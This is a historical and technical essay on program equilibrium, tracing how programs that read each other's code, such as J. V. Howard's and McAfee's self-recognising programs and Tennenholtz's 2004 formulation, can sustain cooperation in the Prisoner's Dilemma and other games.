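Someone writing an inferior program can take advantage of this by storing a copy of the superior program as data. The inferior program cooperates if its opponent is the superior program or a copy of itself, and defects otherwise. If several people do this independently, they produce different inferior types that cooperate with the superior program but not with each other. Suppose there are two superior programs and four copies each of two inferior types. An inferior program gets 2 points from each of the two superior programs, 2 from each of its three copies and 1 from each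 of the four programs of the other inferior type, for a total of 14. A superior program gets 2 from each of its nine opponents, for a total of 18.

This assumes, as J. V. Howard noted, that superior programs recognise one another, which prediction alone would not let them do. He described a version that simulates its opponent for *N* steps, copies the predicted move if the simulated opponent has finished by then, and otherwise defects. Against a copy of itself, it must simulate a program that is also running a simulation. Simulating a program in full takes longer than running it, so the simulated copy cannot finish within *N* steps, and both programs defect.

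Programs with larger values of *N* can predict programs with smaller ones, which produces an endless hierarchy. For every program that always stops, some other program can forecast its moves, but there is no "godlike program superior to all others". J. V. Howard showed that players who know each other's programs may be able to cooperate even if they cannot, in general, forecast each other's moves.

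### One extra space

J. V. Howard also saw the main weakness of self-recognition. Someone could copy his program, insert a few extra spaces in one line and change the matching DATA line. The new program would recognise its own copies as reliably as the old one did. The population would then divide into groups that cooperate internally but defect against one another because of minute differences in their code. Howard remarked that conflicts over such small differences also occur in the real world.

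If three of the five MIRROR programs in the tournament use the original text and two have the extra spaces, the three get 11 points each and the two get 10, compared with 13 when all five matched. The defectors still get 9. In general, a type with *k* copies leads the defectors by *k* − 1 points, so the largest group does best even if its program is no better than the others. This protects an established MIRROR population against small groups of invaders, but it also means a newcomer has to copy the established text exactly.

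A copy can do worse if someone adds the spaces to an instruction but forgets to change the DATA line. The altered program still builds its expected text from the old DATA lines, so it recognises the original program and cooperates with it, but does not recognise copies of itself. The original finds the extra spaces and defects, leaving the altered program with 0.

J. V. Howard described a "genuine problem": how to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without becoming open to exploitation. Programs that compare subroutines can cooperate despite differences elsewhere in their code, but an extra space in the subroutine would still prevent cooperation. Barasz and colleagues, who called the self-recognising program CliqueBot, considered adding a list of other acceptable programs. Such a list works only if the programmers have anticipated one another, and the programs still cannot judge an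 unfamiliar opponent.

Wärneryd showed that players can cooperate without having identical strategies. He divided strategies into two classes and let each player see only the class of the opponent's strategy. Strategies in the first class cooperate with that class, and those in the second defect against it. If two players both cooperate with the first class and defect against the second, their own strategies are in the first class, so they cooperate and get 2 each. A player who switches to a strategy in the second class gets 1, so neither gains by switching. Both would also cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, whose strategy is different but also in the first class. Players therefore need to know only how an opponent treats cooperators. Wärneryd gave them this information, but a program would have to work it out from the opponent's text.

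### McAfee's article

McAfee wrote "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions" while he was at the University of Western Ontario. Logicians call a function effectively computable if a mechanical procedure can calculate its values. McAfee's department issued a series of research reports, but an economist who looked through it would probably not have found the article. RePEc, an online index of economics papers, has a page titled *Randolph Preston McAfee* that lists four reports he wrote or co-wrote for the series in 1984, and the article is not among them.

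*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists an address for McAfee's article on his personal website, but the text remains difficult to obtain, and the evidence for its contents comes from later authors. LaVictoire and colleagues describe a setting in which two algorithms can read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. McAfee presented an algorithm that always returns an answer, cooperates with itself and never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It does this by comparing the opponent's code with its own, as J. V. Howard's program does.

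They also report that J. V. Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee "pinpointed a formula in the language of recursion theory", the branch of logic to which Kleene's theorem belongs. Although their inventors had the same idea, the two programs would therefore have failed to recognise each other and defected, even with an interpreter that let each read the other's language.

Barasz and colleagues give the same account of McAfee's program, but their paper is another version of LaVictoire and colleagues' paper, by the same six people. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) provides separate support by crediting both McAfee and J. V. Howard with the program that cooperates only with an identical program. It calls this program the earliest cooperative program equilibrium for the Prisoner's Dilemma. These descriptions establish what McAfee's program did, but not how he stated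 his theorem or what other economic decisions he discussed.

The earliest testimony is a last-minute note by J. V. Howard. He attached it to his remark that standard methods of mathematical logic make it fairly easy to write a program that recognises itself, and wrote that "this result, and its application to the PD [Prisoner's Dilemma], were established independently" by McAfee. "This result" is evidently the existence of a self-recognising program. J. V. Howard also gave the title and date of McAfee's article and named McAfee's university.

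Wärneryd gives a different history. He credits McAfee, Binmore, Luca Anderlini and David Canning with introducing games between Turing machines that read each other's descriptions, and presents J. V. Howard, Nir Vulkan and Tennenholtz as building on that idea with programs that recognise their copies. This cannot be right about J. V. Howard, because Wärneryd's own references date Anderlini's paper to 1990 and Canning's to 1992, after J. V. Howard's had appeared, and the note shows that J. V. Howard learned of McAfee's article too late to build on it. Wärneryd also leaves out McAfee's self-recognising program.

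The note gives McAfee priority by four years, so there was no reason to overstate J. V. Howard's originality in it. The claim of independence is more plausible still because he already knew the methods that the construction needs, having published "Computable Explanations" in a journal of mathematical logic in 1975. The note does not address whether Binmore had heard of McAfee's work before suggesting players with numbers on their foreheads. If he had, McAfee could have influenced J. V. Howard indirectly without either of them knowing it, but nothing in J. V. Howard's paper suggests this.

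## The self-recognising program in economics from 1988 to 2000

A few economists read J. V. Howard's paper soon after it appeared. Anderlini (1990) cited it two years later in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, published in the same journal. Rubinstein (1998) explained how the self-recognising program works in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, a book of lectures for graduate students, and credited both J. V. Howard and McAfee. Nakayama gave the fullest treatment in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a paper dated December 1999 and printed in 2000, in which programs can recognise close relatives as well as exact copies.

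Few others took up the idea. Most economists who treated players as machines were trying to explain cooperation in repeated games. Nakayama mentions a 1985 result by Abraham Neyman about a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds. A machine with too few internal states cannot count the rounds, so it cannot save its defection for the last one, and cooperation can survive. Neyman's machines have no access to each other's programs. Nakayama wrote that J. V. Howard argued "even more drastically" that machines could cooperate in a single round.

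### Can a program be rational against everyone?

Other economists wanted to know whether a program could be perfectly rational, meaning that it makes the best reply to whatever its opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "always defect" is such a program. In games where the best reply depends on the opponent's move, the program has to predict that move.

Rubinstein used Binmore's setting, in which players can read the opponent's program but not their own. A program needs its own text to predict how an opponent will move against it, and Rubinstein showed how it can find that text. It tests each possible program in turn until it recognises itself, then runs the opponent's program on the text it has found. The search finishes, but the opponent's program may never produce a move. Rubinstein therefore gave each player a default move, which counts if the player's program runs for ever or prints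 something meaningless.

Whether a rational program exists can depend on these defaults. In the game known as the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same move but disagree about which one:

| | Column plays *a* | Column plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays *a*** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays *b*** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the default for both players is *b*, and Row submits a program that predicts Column's move and copies it. If Column's program stops with a move, Row matches it. If Column's program never stops, neither does Row's, and both players get *b*. Row therefore makes the best reply in every case. Two copies of this program simulate each other forever, so both players get *b*, which is an equilibrium. The same method works in any two-player game in which the two default moves are best replies to each other. But if the players in the Battle of the Sexes have different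 defaults, no program can make the best reply to every opponent.

Rubinstein gave another game in which Row cannot have a rational program:

| | Column plays *a* | Column plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays *a*** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays *b*** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays *c*** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

The defaults are again *b*. Row should answer *a* with *a* and *b* with *c*, and should never play *b*. Column can submit a program that predicts Row's move, then plays *b* if Row plays *a*, and *a* if Row plays *c*, so either choice is wrong for Row. If Row's program runs for ever, Row plays the default *b*, which is also a mistake.

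Rubinstein credited many of the ideas in his chapter to Binmore's 1987 article and Anderlini's 1990 paper. Nakayama also cited both works for the basic limits on rational programs, and linked Anderlini to a simpler limit, which is that no program can determine, for every possible opponent, whether that opponent is able to play the game. Nakayama concluded that an outside umpire would have to decide which programs may enter.

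*Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* links these results directly to the self-recognising program by citing both Binmore and J. V. Howard. Library records of its references do not list McAfee, but those records are incomplete and could easily omit an unpublished article. The economist David Canning published work on computable players in 1992, but neither Rubinstein nor Nakayama cites it.

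Anderlini later obtained a positive result by letting players exchange messages instead of reading programs. *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games* (Anderlini 1995) studies games in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than any other. In one example, each player gets 3 if both choose the first move, 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if their moves differ. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and messages alone do not rule out the worse one, because players can ignore them. Anderlini added small random mistakes and required both the strategies and the probabilities of the mistakes to be computable. A player can then always find a message that makes an intention to cooperate believable enough, and only the best outcome remains. This does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player gains by promising to cooperate and then defecting.

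### Rubinstein's equilibrium of machines

Rubinstein thought the lack of a perfectly rational program was a poor reason to study bounded rationality, since limits on time and memory cause more interesting difficulties. He found a more constructive use for programs that recognise themselves.

He compared three reasons a player might give for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" does not determine what happens when both players say it. "I cooperate because my opponent will otherwise defect" requires each player to know intentions that depend on their own move. But a program can follow the rule "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" if being alike means having the same text.

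Rubinstein stated the program as a single English sentence of the form

*T* is *T*

J. V. Howard's English version has this structure, but without the quotation marks. *T* contains the word "is" twice, so it can refer to the middle of the sentence as the third "is". It requires the opponent's text to have *T* on both sides of that word.

Rubinstein then defined a program game, which he called a machine game, and noted that two self-recognising machines form a Nash equilibrium. Tennenholtz later called this a program equilibrium. J. V. Howard had judged his program by its success in a tournament, whereas Rubinstein asked whether a player could gain by replacing it.

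Rubinstein also stated a folk theorem for these games. He called a pair of moves enforceable if each player has a punishing move that holds the other to no more than the payoff from that pair, whatever the other does. Any enforceable pair is the outcome of some equilibrium between machines. In that equilibrium, each player submits a machine that makes its move from the pair against the other's chosen machine and the punishing move against any other machine. A player who switches to a different machine is therefore punished and gains nothing. This requires two machines that recognise each other, even if their texts differ, and Rubinstein left their construction as an exercise. J. V. Howard had already described such a pair of machines as a model of symbiosis.

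The theorem covers only non-random punishments. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Neither player has a move that always prevents the other from winning, so no pair of moves is enforceable. Even so, the book contained the equilibrium and a version of its folk theorem six years before Tennenholtz's paper. Rubinstein gave them about a page at the end of a short chapter and did not name either one.

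Rubinstein wrote in the notes to that chapter that his presentation of the self-recognising machine followed J. V. Howard, and he told readers to "see also" McAfee. He had begun giving these lectures in 1989 at the London School of Economics, where J. V. Howard worked, and may have learned of J. V. Howard's paper there. It is harder to tell whether he had read McAfee's article, because he listed it as an unpublished manuscript with the same title and date that J. V. Howard had given, and could have taken the reference from J. V. Howard's paper.

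### Nakayama's families of programs

Nakayama defined the self-recognising program as one that computes a function from the opponent's program to a move. The recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist, and there are infinitely many of them. Each defects against all the others. Nakayama thought this wasteful, because two programs can behave identically even when their code differs slightly.

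Nakayama showed that no program can carry out the obvious remedy, which is to cooperate with every program that computes the same function as itself, meaning that it gives the same output for every input. The proof uses Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. Computing the same function as *x* is one such property.

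Nakayama therefore chose a narrower relation that a program can check. He fixed a finite list of idle instructions, which have no effect on what a program does. Two programs are kin if both can be made from the same original, their ancestor, by adding any number of idle instructions at the end. Each ancestor therefore has infinitely many descendants. A program can check whether two programs are kin by removing the idle instructions from the end of each and comparing what is left.

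A kinship-recognising program cooperates with its kin and defects against all other programs. To prove that one exists, Nakayama started with a program that reads two texts and prints "cooperate" if they are kin and "defect" if they are not. By the recursion theorem, there is a program *x* that reads only its opponent's text and prints what the first program would print if given both that text and the text of *x*. If the list of idle instructions is empty, *x* has no kin but itself, so it is the ordinary self-recognising program.

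If *y* is *x* with idle instructions added, *y* makes the same moves as *x* and belongs to the same family, so each cooperates with the other. J. V. Howard suggested comparing subroutines, but a program could contain the right subroutine without using it. This cannot happen in Nakayama's families, because the part the programs share determines everything they do.

This was an early answer to brittleness, but it tolerated differences only at the end of a program. J. V. Howard's extra spaces were in the middle of a line, so two programs that differ by such spaces are not kin. A broader kinship test could ignore the spaces, as long as they do not change what the program does. But two people who write kinship-recognising programs without consulting each other will probably start from different ancestors, and their programs will defect against each other. So the players must still agree on a text,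 though they no longer have to copy it perfectly.

### Self-sacrifice and the limits of recognition

A change outside the permitted list can lower a program's payoff even if the program still computes the same function. Let *x* be a self-recognising program, and let *z* be a different program that computes the same function. Since *x* cooperates only with *x*, *z* also cooperates only with *x*. When they meet, *z* cooperates but *x* defects, because *z*'s text differs from its own. With Nakayama's payoffs, *x* gets 4 and *z* gets 0. Two copies of *z* defect against each other and get 1 each, while two copies of *x* get 3 each. Nakayama called *z* self-sacrificing. An example is the altered copy of J. V. Howard's program, which had new spaces in an instruction but none in the matching DATA line.

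The same happens to families if someone puts an idle instruction at the beginning of a kinship-recognising program instead of at the end. The new program still cooperates with the whole family, but the family does not recognise it and defects. Nakayama described such a program as altruistic, though it differs from the programs that exploit it only by a misplaced instruction. He thought every checkable kinship relation would produce such outsiders, but this holds only if kin always compute the same function. If all programs counted as kin, there would be no outsiders.

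To cooperate across families, kinship-recognising programs would need to recognise any other program that follows the same kinship rule, whatever its ancestor. Nakayama again used Rice's theorem to argue that this is impossible, but the theorem does not apply directly. It concerns properties shared by all programs that compute the same function, and being a kinship-recognising program is not such a property. Nakayama's own self-sacrificing program computes the same function as a kinship-recognising program, but it is not one because it defects against itself.

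His conclusion is nevertheless correct, and it can be proved directly with the recursion theorem. Suppose that some test could always identify kinship-recognising programs. Someone could then write a program that applies the test to its own text. If the test accepts the program, the program defects against everyone, including itself. If the test rejects it, the program cooperates with its kin and defects against everyone else. The test is therefore wrong in both cases.

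Nakayama added that this problem is harder than deciding whether a program will stop. If a program stops, running it for long enough will confirm that. But no procedure can list without error all the programs that recognise kinship, or all those that don't, because a single program has to behave correctly against infinitely many opponents. A program could still cooperate with some strangers if it could verify their behaviour, but Nakayama did not look for a way to do this.

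Nakayama cited J. V. Howard, Rubinstein, Binmore and Anderlini, but not McAfee. He had used the book in which Rubinstein mentions McAfee, so he could have seen McAfee's name there. Readers who relied on Nakayama's reference list would not have learned that anyone reached the result before J. V. Howard.

### Recognition without programs

Self-recognition also appeared in evolutionary economics, where the players were not programs. Levine and Pesendorfer (1999), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, modelled a population whose members usually adopt the most successful strategy in use, sometimes copy another player at random, and very rarely try something new. In the simplest case, players can tell whether an opponent uses the same strategy. In the long run, the population settles on a strategy that cooperates with itself and punishes all others.

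In J. V. Howard's tournament, even two self-recognising players outscore any number of defectors, so a few chance copies of a self-recognising player are enough to convert the population. To convert it back, nearly everyone would have to copy a defector by chance.

Levine and Pesendorfer also found that two versions of the winning strategy may fail to recognise each other because of an irrelevant detail, just as an extra space can stop two otherwise identical programs from matching. The population occasionally changes from one version to the other, and the two groups punish each other during the change. If recognition is unreliable, players sometimes punish opponents who use the same strategy but appear different. Cooperation then declines and may disappear, and some populations do worse than if they had ignored the signals. A strategy that can pass for any other also destroys cooperation.

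The paper's introduction discusses earlier work but mentions neither McAfee nor J. V. Howard. One of its main illustrations is a person who blushes when lying, an example from the economist Robert Frank. The paper's idea of self-recognition probably came from evolutionary theory rather than from the earlier programs. The paper appeared in a journal as *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* (2007), more than seven years after its first draft.

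Their model assumes players can recognise their own strategy in others, but does not explain how. Levine and Szentes (2006), in *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?*, showed that no general method can determine whether two Turing machines compute the same function, and discussed what this means for evolution and repeated play. A program can therefore recognise an opponent whose text matches its own, but not every opponent that behaves the same way. Nakayama had run into the same problem in 1999. Balázs Szentes later returned to self-reference in work with Michael Peters on contracts that refer to one another.

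## Tennenholtz defines program equilibrium in 2004

*Games and Economic Behavior* published Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* in 2004, sixteen years after J. V. Howard's self-recognising program appeared in print and six years after Rubinstein's folk theorem. He cites neither. Tennenholtz worked at the Technion in Haifa and wrote the paper during a stay in Stanford's computer science department, with internet markets in mind. Its eleven pages contain a definition, two theorems and a small programming language.

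### Agents on a shared computer

Researchers had adapted economic theory to the internet, for example by studying networks in which each user selfishly picks a route. Tennenholtz observed that this work would apply equally to human players, although people were starting to hand decisions to software. A bidder on eBay, for instance, could tell a simple program, called a proxy, how to bid. When several such programs run on one computer for different owners, each can refer to what the others are computing, and Tennenholtz wanted economic theory to take this into account.

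In his example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some of their private disk space to public use. Both would rather that they both open their space than that neither does, but each does best by staying closed while the other opens. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with opening as cooperation. The programmers submit programs to decide for them.

Von Neumann described programs as files in a 1945 report on an early computer, the EDVAC. Tennenholtz found it "hard to ignore" that von Neumann was founding game theory at about the same time, in his 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern. But Tennenholtz also needed the concept of equilibrium in non-cooperative games, which was introduced only in the 1950s.

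In his model, the computer runs the programs but does not necessarily carry out the moves. It may only report which strategy each program has selected, and the players' strategies then take effect simultaneously. The results therefore depend on the assumption that these reports are binding. If both programs selected cooperation and Row could still overrule the report, Row would defect and get 3 instead of 2. Nigel Howard's metagames had the same weakness.

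### A language without loops

A claim that no other program does better makes sense only if it is clear which programs are available. Tennenholtz therefore defined a language in an appendix, using a formal grammar that determines which strings of symbols count as programs. A program is a sequence of instructions, and there are only a few types:

- Store a mixed strategy in a variable.
- Play a mixed strategy, which ends the run. The command for this is DO.
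- Compare two items and continue in one of two ways, depending on whether they are equal.
- Stop.

The items can be mixed strategies, players' numbers or whole programs. P1 stands for the text of player 1's program, P2 for the text of player 2's, and so on. MY PROGRAM stands for the text of the program that contains those words, and MY INDEX for the number of the player who submitted it. Tennenholtz's programs can be much shorter than J. V. Howard's 37 lines of BASIC because the computer gives them their own text, while Howard's program had to carry a description of itself.

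No instruction sends the computer back to an earlier line or makes it run another player's program. A run therefore carries out each instruction at most once and must end, so two programs cannot get stuck simulating each other.

A program could still stop without choosing a move if some path through it contains no DO command or reaches a DO command whose variable is empty. Anyone can check for this because the number of paths is finite. Tennenholtz gives the owner of a faulty program a very low payoff and the other players very high ones, so nobody has a reason to submit a faulty program. He notes that other languages would also work if every program were guaranteed to choose a move whatever the other players submitted. No general method can check this for programs in an unrestricted language.

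The language is simple partly because it has no instructions for examining part of a text or for quoting a particular program to compare against. In a two-player game, a program can therefore check only whether its text is identical to its opponent's. However long the program is, it amounts to two mixed strategies, one for a match and one for a mismatch. The language cannot express J. V. Howard's comparison of subroutines or Nakayama's kinship test.

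This also rules out cooperation between programs with different texts. Suppose Row and Column have submitted different programs. Row could switch to any other program that differs from Column's, and Column's move would stay the same. The same is true for Column, so in equilibrium each player's move must be a best reply to the other's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. Cooper and colleagues call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle", but his language offers players no sturdier way to get more than a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

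### The definition and the first theorem

Let *p*ᵢ be player *i*'s program, and let *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) be player *i*'s average payoff when the players submit these programs. The programs form a program equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative program *p*′ᵢ,

*U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*′ᵢ, …, *p*ₙ) ≤ *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ᵢ, …, *p*ₙ).

This makes it a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs, as Tennenholtz points out.

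Tennenholtz's first theorem is that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. He writes a mixed strategy as a pair of probabilities, with cooperation first, so DO(1,0) means "cooperate" and DO(0,1) means "defect". Both players submit this program:

`IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0); ELSE DO(0,1); STOP;`

If both do so, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Column submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so Row's program defects. If Column's new program cooperates with probability *q*, Column gets 0 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 − *q*, which is at most 1. Column therefore loses at least one point by changing programs. The same is true of Row, so this is an equilibrium. The proof works for any payoffs in the order that defines a Prisoner's Dilemma.

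The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it. Two programs that consist only of DO(0,1) are also in equilibrium, because neither player gains by cooperating with a program that always defects. Tennenholtz does not discuss how the players would come to submit the same text.

### One program for every player

His second theorem applies to any game with finitely many players and moves. If a set of mixed strategies, one for each player, gives everyone an individually rational average payoff, then there is a program equilibrium in which the players use exactly those strategies.

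In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players cooperate after a match and defect after a mismatch. In other games, the players may have to act differently from each other, and punishing player 1 may require different moves from punishing player 2. Tennenholtz still gives everyone the same program text, which contains the instructions for every player. Each copy uses MY INDEX to find its player's instructions.

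The text begins by storing a table of mixed strategies. With three players, the table has this layout:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | Agreed strategy | Punish player 1 | Punish player 1 |
| **Row 2** | Punish player 2 | Agreed strategy | Punish player 2 |
| **Row 3** | Punish player 3 | Punish player 3 | Agreed strategy |

The punishments in each row are strategies that together hold one player to the threat point. A game may have several such sets of strategies, and combining strategies from different sets might not work. Since all the players have the same table, they all use the same set.

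After storing the table, the copy submitted by player *j* does the following:

1. Unless *j* is player 1, compare player 1's text with its own. If they differ, play the strategy in row 1, column *j*, and stop.
2. Do the same for each of the other players in turn, using that player's row.
3. If every text matches, play the agreed strategy for player *j*.

Suppose three programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to the others. A programmer who opens it loses one point and gives each of the other two one point. Each gets 1 if all three open their disks and 0 if none do. A programmer who stays closed while the other two open gets 2. The agreed strategy is to open, and every punishment is to stay closed.

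Player 2 now submits a different program, hoping to get 2. Player 1's copy skips player 1, compares player 2's text with its own, and stays closed because they differ. Player 3's copy first checks player 1's text, which matches, and then player 2's, which doesn't, so it also stays closed. Player 2 gets 0 by staying closed or −1 by opening, compared with 1 under the agreement.

The general proof follows the same steps. If everyone submits the shared text, all the programs match and the players use the agreed strategies. If only player *k* submits something else, each of the other programs finds a mismatch only at player *k*, and together they hold player *k* to the threat point, *v*ₖ. Player *k* would have received at least *v*ₖ under the agreement, and so gains nothing by deviating.

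If two players change their programs together, the remaining copies stop checking at the first mismatch and punish only the lower-numbered deviator. This does not affect the theorem, because an equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one player at a time.

Tennenholtz also states the converse, that every program equilibrium gives each player at least the threat point, but his proof does not cover it. The converse needs an argument because a player who switches to a best reply must submit a new text, and the other programs may react to it. In Tennenholtz's language, programs can check only which programs are identical. If player *k* submits a text that matches no other player's, the other programs make the same moves whatever that text contains. Player *k* can therefore work out those moves and write a best reply to them, adding useless instructions if necessary to keep the text different.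 This earns at least *v*ₖ, by the definition of the threat point.

This argument could fail in a richer language when there are three or more players. If the other programs could read the probabilities in player *k*'s text, they could choose a different punishment for each mixture and might push player *k* below *v*ₖ.

Tennenholtz's theorem, unlike the first theorem in his 2004 paper, was new mathematics. It goes further than Rubinstein's because it covers any number of players, allows random punishments and comes with a program. In matching pennies, for example, Rubinstein's theorem yields no equilibrium, but under Tennenholtz's both players can toss a fair coin, and each can punish a deviator by doing the same.

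### Which payoffs the players can reach

With J. V. Howard's payoffs, if Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, they get

- Row: 1 − *p* + 2*q*
- Column: 1 − *q* + 2*p*

Each player's threat point is 1. Suppose they agree that Row will always cooperate and Column will cooperate half the time, so *p* = 1 and *q* = 1/2. Row then gets 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and Column gets 1 − 1/2 + 2 = 2.5.

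The shared program stores (1,0) as Row's agreed strategy, (1/2,1/2) as Column's, and (0,1) as the punishment for either player. A player who submits a different program therefore faces a certain defection:

| Player | Payoff under the agreement | Best payoff after changing programs |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 1 | 1 |
| Column | 2.5 | 1 |

Neither player gains by changing programs, so this is a program equilibrium. Always defecting would give Column 3 if Row kept cooperating, but Row's program defects in response because the text of Column's program is different. Row would lose nothing by leaving the agreement, which gives Row only the threat point. If Column cooperated with probability 0.6, Row would get 1.2 and Column 2.4, and either player would lose by changing programs.

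More generally, Row gets at least 1 if 2*q* ≥ *p*, and Column does if 2*p* ≥ *q*. Program equilibria can therefore support any agreement in which each player cooperates at least half as often as the other. The resulting payoffs fill a quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (1, 2.5), (2, 2) and (2.5, 1). Without programs, the only equilibrium payoffs are (1, 1).

Tennenholtz's theorem covers only the case where players randomise independently. He noted in a footnote that the result does not use a "convex hull" of programs, which would also include averages between different outcomes, and he left mixtures of programs for further study.

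The restriction matters in the Battle of the Sexes, where the players get 2 and 1 if both play *a*, 1 and 2 if both play *b*, and nothing otherwise. If they used a shared coin to choose between *a* and *b*, each would get 1.5 on average. If they used separate private coins, they would often choose different actions. If Row plays *a* with probability *p* and Column plays it with probability *q*, their payoffs are equal only when *p* + *q* = 1. Each then gets 3*pq*, which is at most 0.75. Tennenholtz's theorem supports payoffs of 0.75 each but not 1.5. Kalai and coauthors, who described program equilibrium as "sophisticated conditional delegation" in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, later extended the result to correlated strategies.

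Tennenholtz also noted that a computer cannot store every probability exactly. With *k* binary digits, it can represent a probability only to within about 2⁻ᵏ. This slightly weakens some punishments. To hold Row to the threat point of 2/3 in the Battle of the Sexes, Column has to play *a* with probability exactly 1/3. With eight binary digits, the nearest available value is 85/256, which lets Row get about 0.668 instead of 0.667. Row would therefore gain slightly by deviating from an agreement worth exactly 2/3, but not from one worth 0.75.

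### Whom Tennenholtz credits

Besides von Neumann's report and the folk theorems, Tennenholtz discussed several lines of research that he thought had mostly "superficial" similarity to his own. They included work on devices that help players communicate or correlate their moves, and on players with limited memory.

Tennenholtz's manuscript has sixteen references, none of them to McAfee, J. V. Howard, Binmore, Anderlini or Nakayama. It cites Rubinstein's 1986 article about simple machines that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but not Rubinstein's 1998 book, which already contained the equilibrium and a version of its folk theorem. Tennenholtz probably did not know this, because he presented his own paper as "a totally different connection" between computing and game theory.

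The published article appears to have the same gaps as the manuscript. An online index of mathematical papers lists twelve works cited in the published version, ten of them with titles. The manuscript cites all ten, and none is by McAfee or J. V. Howard. The two untitled entries could easily be among the manuscript's six other references, which include two books and a patent. The wording changed a little before publication, since the printed abstract has "1940s" where the manuscript has "40s", but there is no sign of a new source.

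However, the name Howard does appear in the manuscript, in the remark about conditional moves "as discussed by e.g. Howard and Danielson". Tennenholtz gives no initials and lists no work by either of them. His footnote cites only the encyclopedia's section on transparency.

Anyone who follows that footnote now could easily pick the wrong Howard. In the current entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the transparency section introduces Danielson's approach and immediately adds that J. V. Howard discussed it earlier. It is tempting to conclude that these are Tennenholtz's "Howard and Danielson". But the footnote leads to a page that has changed since he cited it:

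| Version of the entry | Howards named in the transparency section |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | Nigel Howard |
| August 2003 | Nigel Howard |
| A later revision, with references from 2005 | Nigel Howard and J. V. Howard |
| Current | Nigel Howard and J. V. Howard |

In the October 2001 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher Steven Kuhn discussed Nigel Howard's metagames and then Danielson's programs. He left that section essentially unchanged in the August 2003 revision, which was still the current edition of Kuhn (1997) in spring 2004. The sentence about J. V. Howard therefore came too late for Tennenholtz to have seen it while writing the paper. The revision that contains it also lists both Howards in its bibliography. Even if an earlier bibliography had included J. V. Howard's paper, nothing in the transparency section would have directed a reader to it.

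Tennenholtz's wording also fits the older text. The section in the 2003 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens by saying that transparency is another way to introduce "conditional moves", the phrase Tennenholtz uses. It gives Nigel Howard's full name once and then calls him only "Howard". He comes before Danielson, as in Tennenholtz's sentence.

Tennenholtz almost certainly meant Nigel Howard. If he had meant J. V. Howard, he would have known of a paper with the same program as his first theorem, yet mentioned its author only in connection with conditional moves, without citing the paper. He would also have had a good reason to include initials, because J. V. Howard discusses Nigel Howard's work near the beginning of that paper.

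Tennenholtz's claim to have found a new connection suggests that he had not heard of J. V. Howard's paper, although he could have known of it and left it out. There is also no sign that a referee for the journal recognised the program and asked for a citation.

Tennenholtz's mention of "Howard" almost certainly refers to a different man and a different theory from those of the 1988 paper. But a reader who knows that van der Hoek and colleagues later credited J. V. Howard might think Tennenholtz was acknowledging that he had built on that paper.

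## Kalai and coauthors: commitment devices, 2007 to 2010

Adam Tauman Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a folk theorem for two-player games that, unlike Tennenholtz's, also covers correlated strategies. They used commitment devices instead of programs. Each device determines a player's move based on the device the opponent has chosen. Ehud Kalai, a game theorist at Northwestern University, had been working on commitments since the early 1980s.

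### Negotiations, price promises and agents

Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1956 that players can gain by committing to a move before a game starts. A simple commitment does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best reply to a binding promise of cooperation is to defect. In *Preplay negotiations and the prisoner's dilemma* (1981), Ehud Kalai let the players negotiate before the game, in one or more rounds starting from some pair of moves. *Resolution of the N-Person Prisoners’ Dilemma by Kalai's Preplay Negotiation Procedure* extends the results for two players to larger groups. One round of negotiation is enough to create a cooperative equilibrium, and with two or more rounds there is one from every starting point.

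Shops make a conditional commitment when they promise to match their competitors' prices. Kalai and Satterthwaite (1986), in *The Kinked Demand Curve*, found that such promises can keep prices at the monopoly level. Bhaskar (2007), in a note also called *The Kinked Demand Curve*, gives a simple variant of their model. Firms first post prices, and each may then charge any price at or above the lowest one posted. A firm that charges more than a rival sells nothing, so all firms charge the lowest posted price.

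Suppose two shops have no costs and customers buy 10 − *p* units at price *p*. Together, the shops earn the most at a price of 5, which brings in 25, or 12.5 each. If one shop cut its price to 4 while the other still charged 5, it would take the whole market and earn 24. But if the other shop matches the cut, each earns 12, so neither has a reason to cut first.

Ehud Kalai's third approach was delegation. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied players who hire agents to play for them under contracts that everyone can see. They showed that suitable contracts can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the only equilibrium in which all threats are believable. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can be made better off without making another worse off. The paper's main example was a market in which two firms each decide how much to produce.

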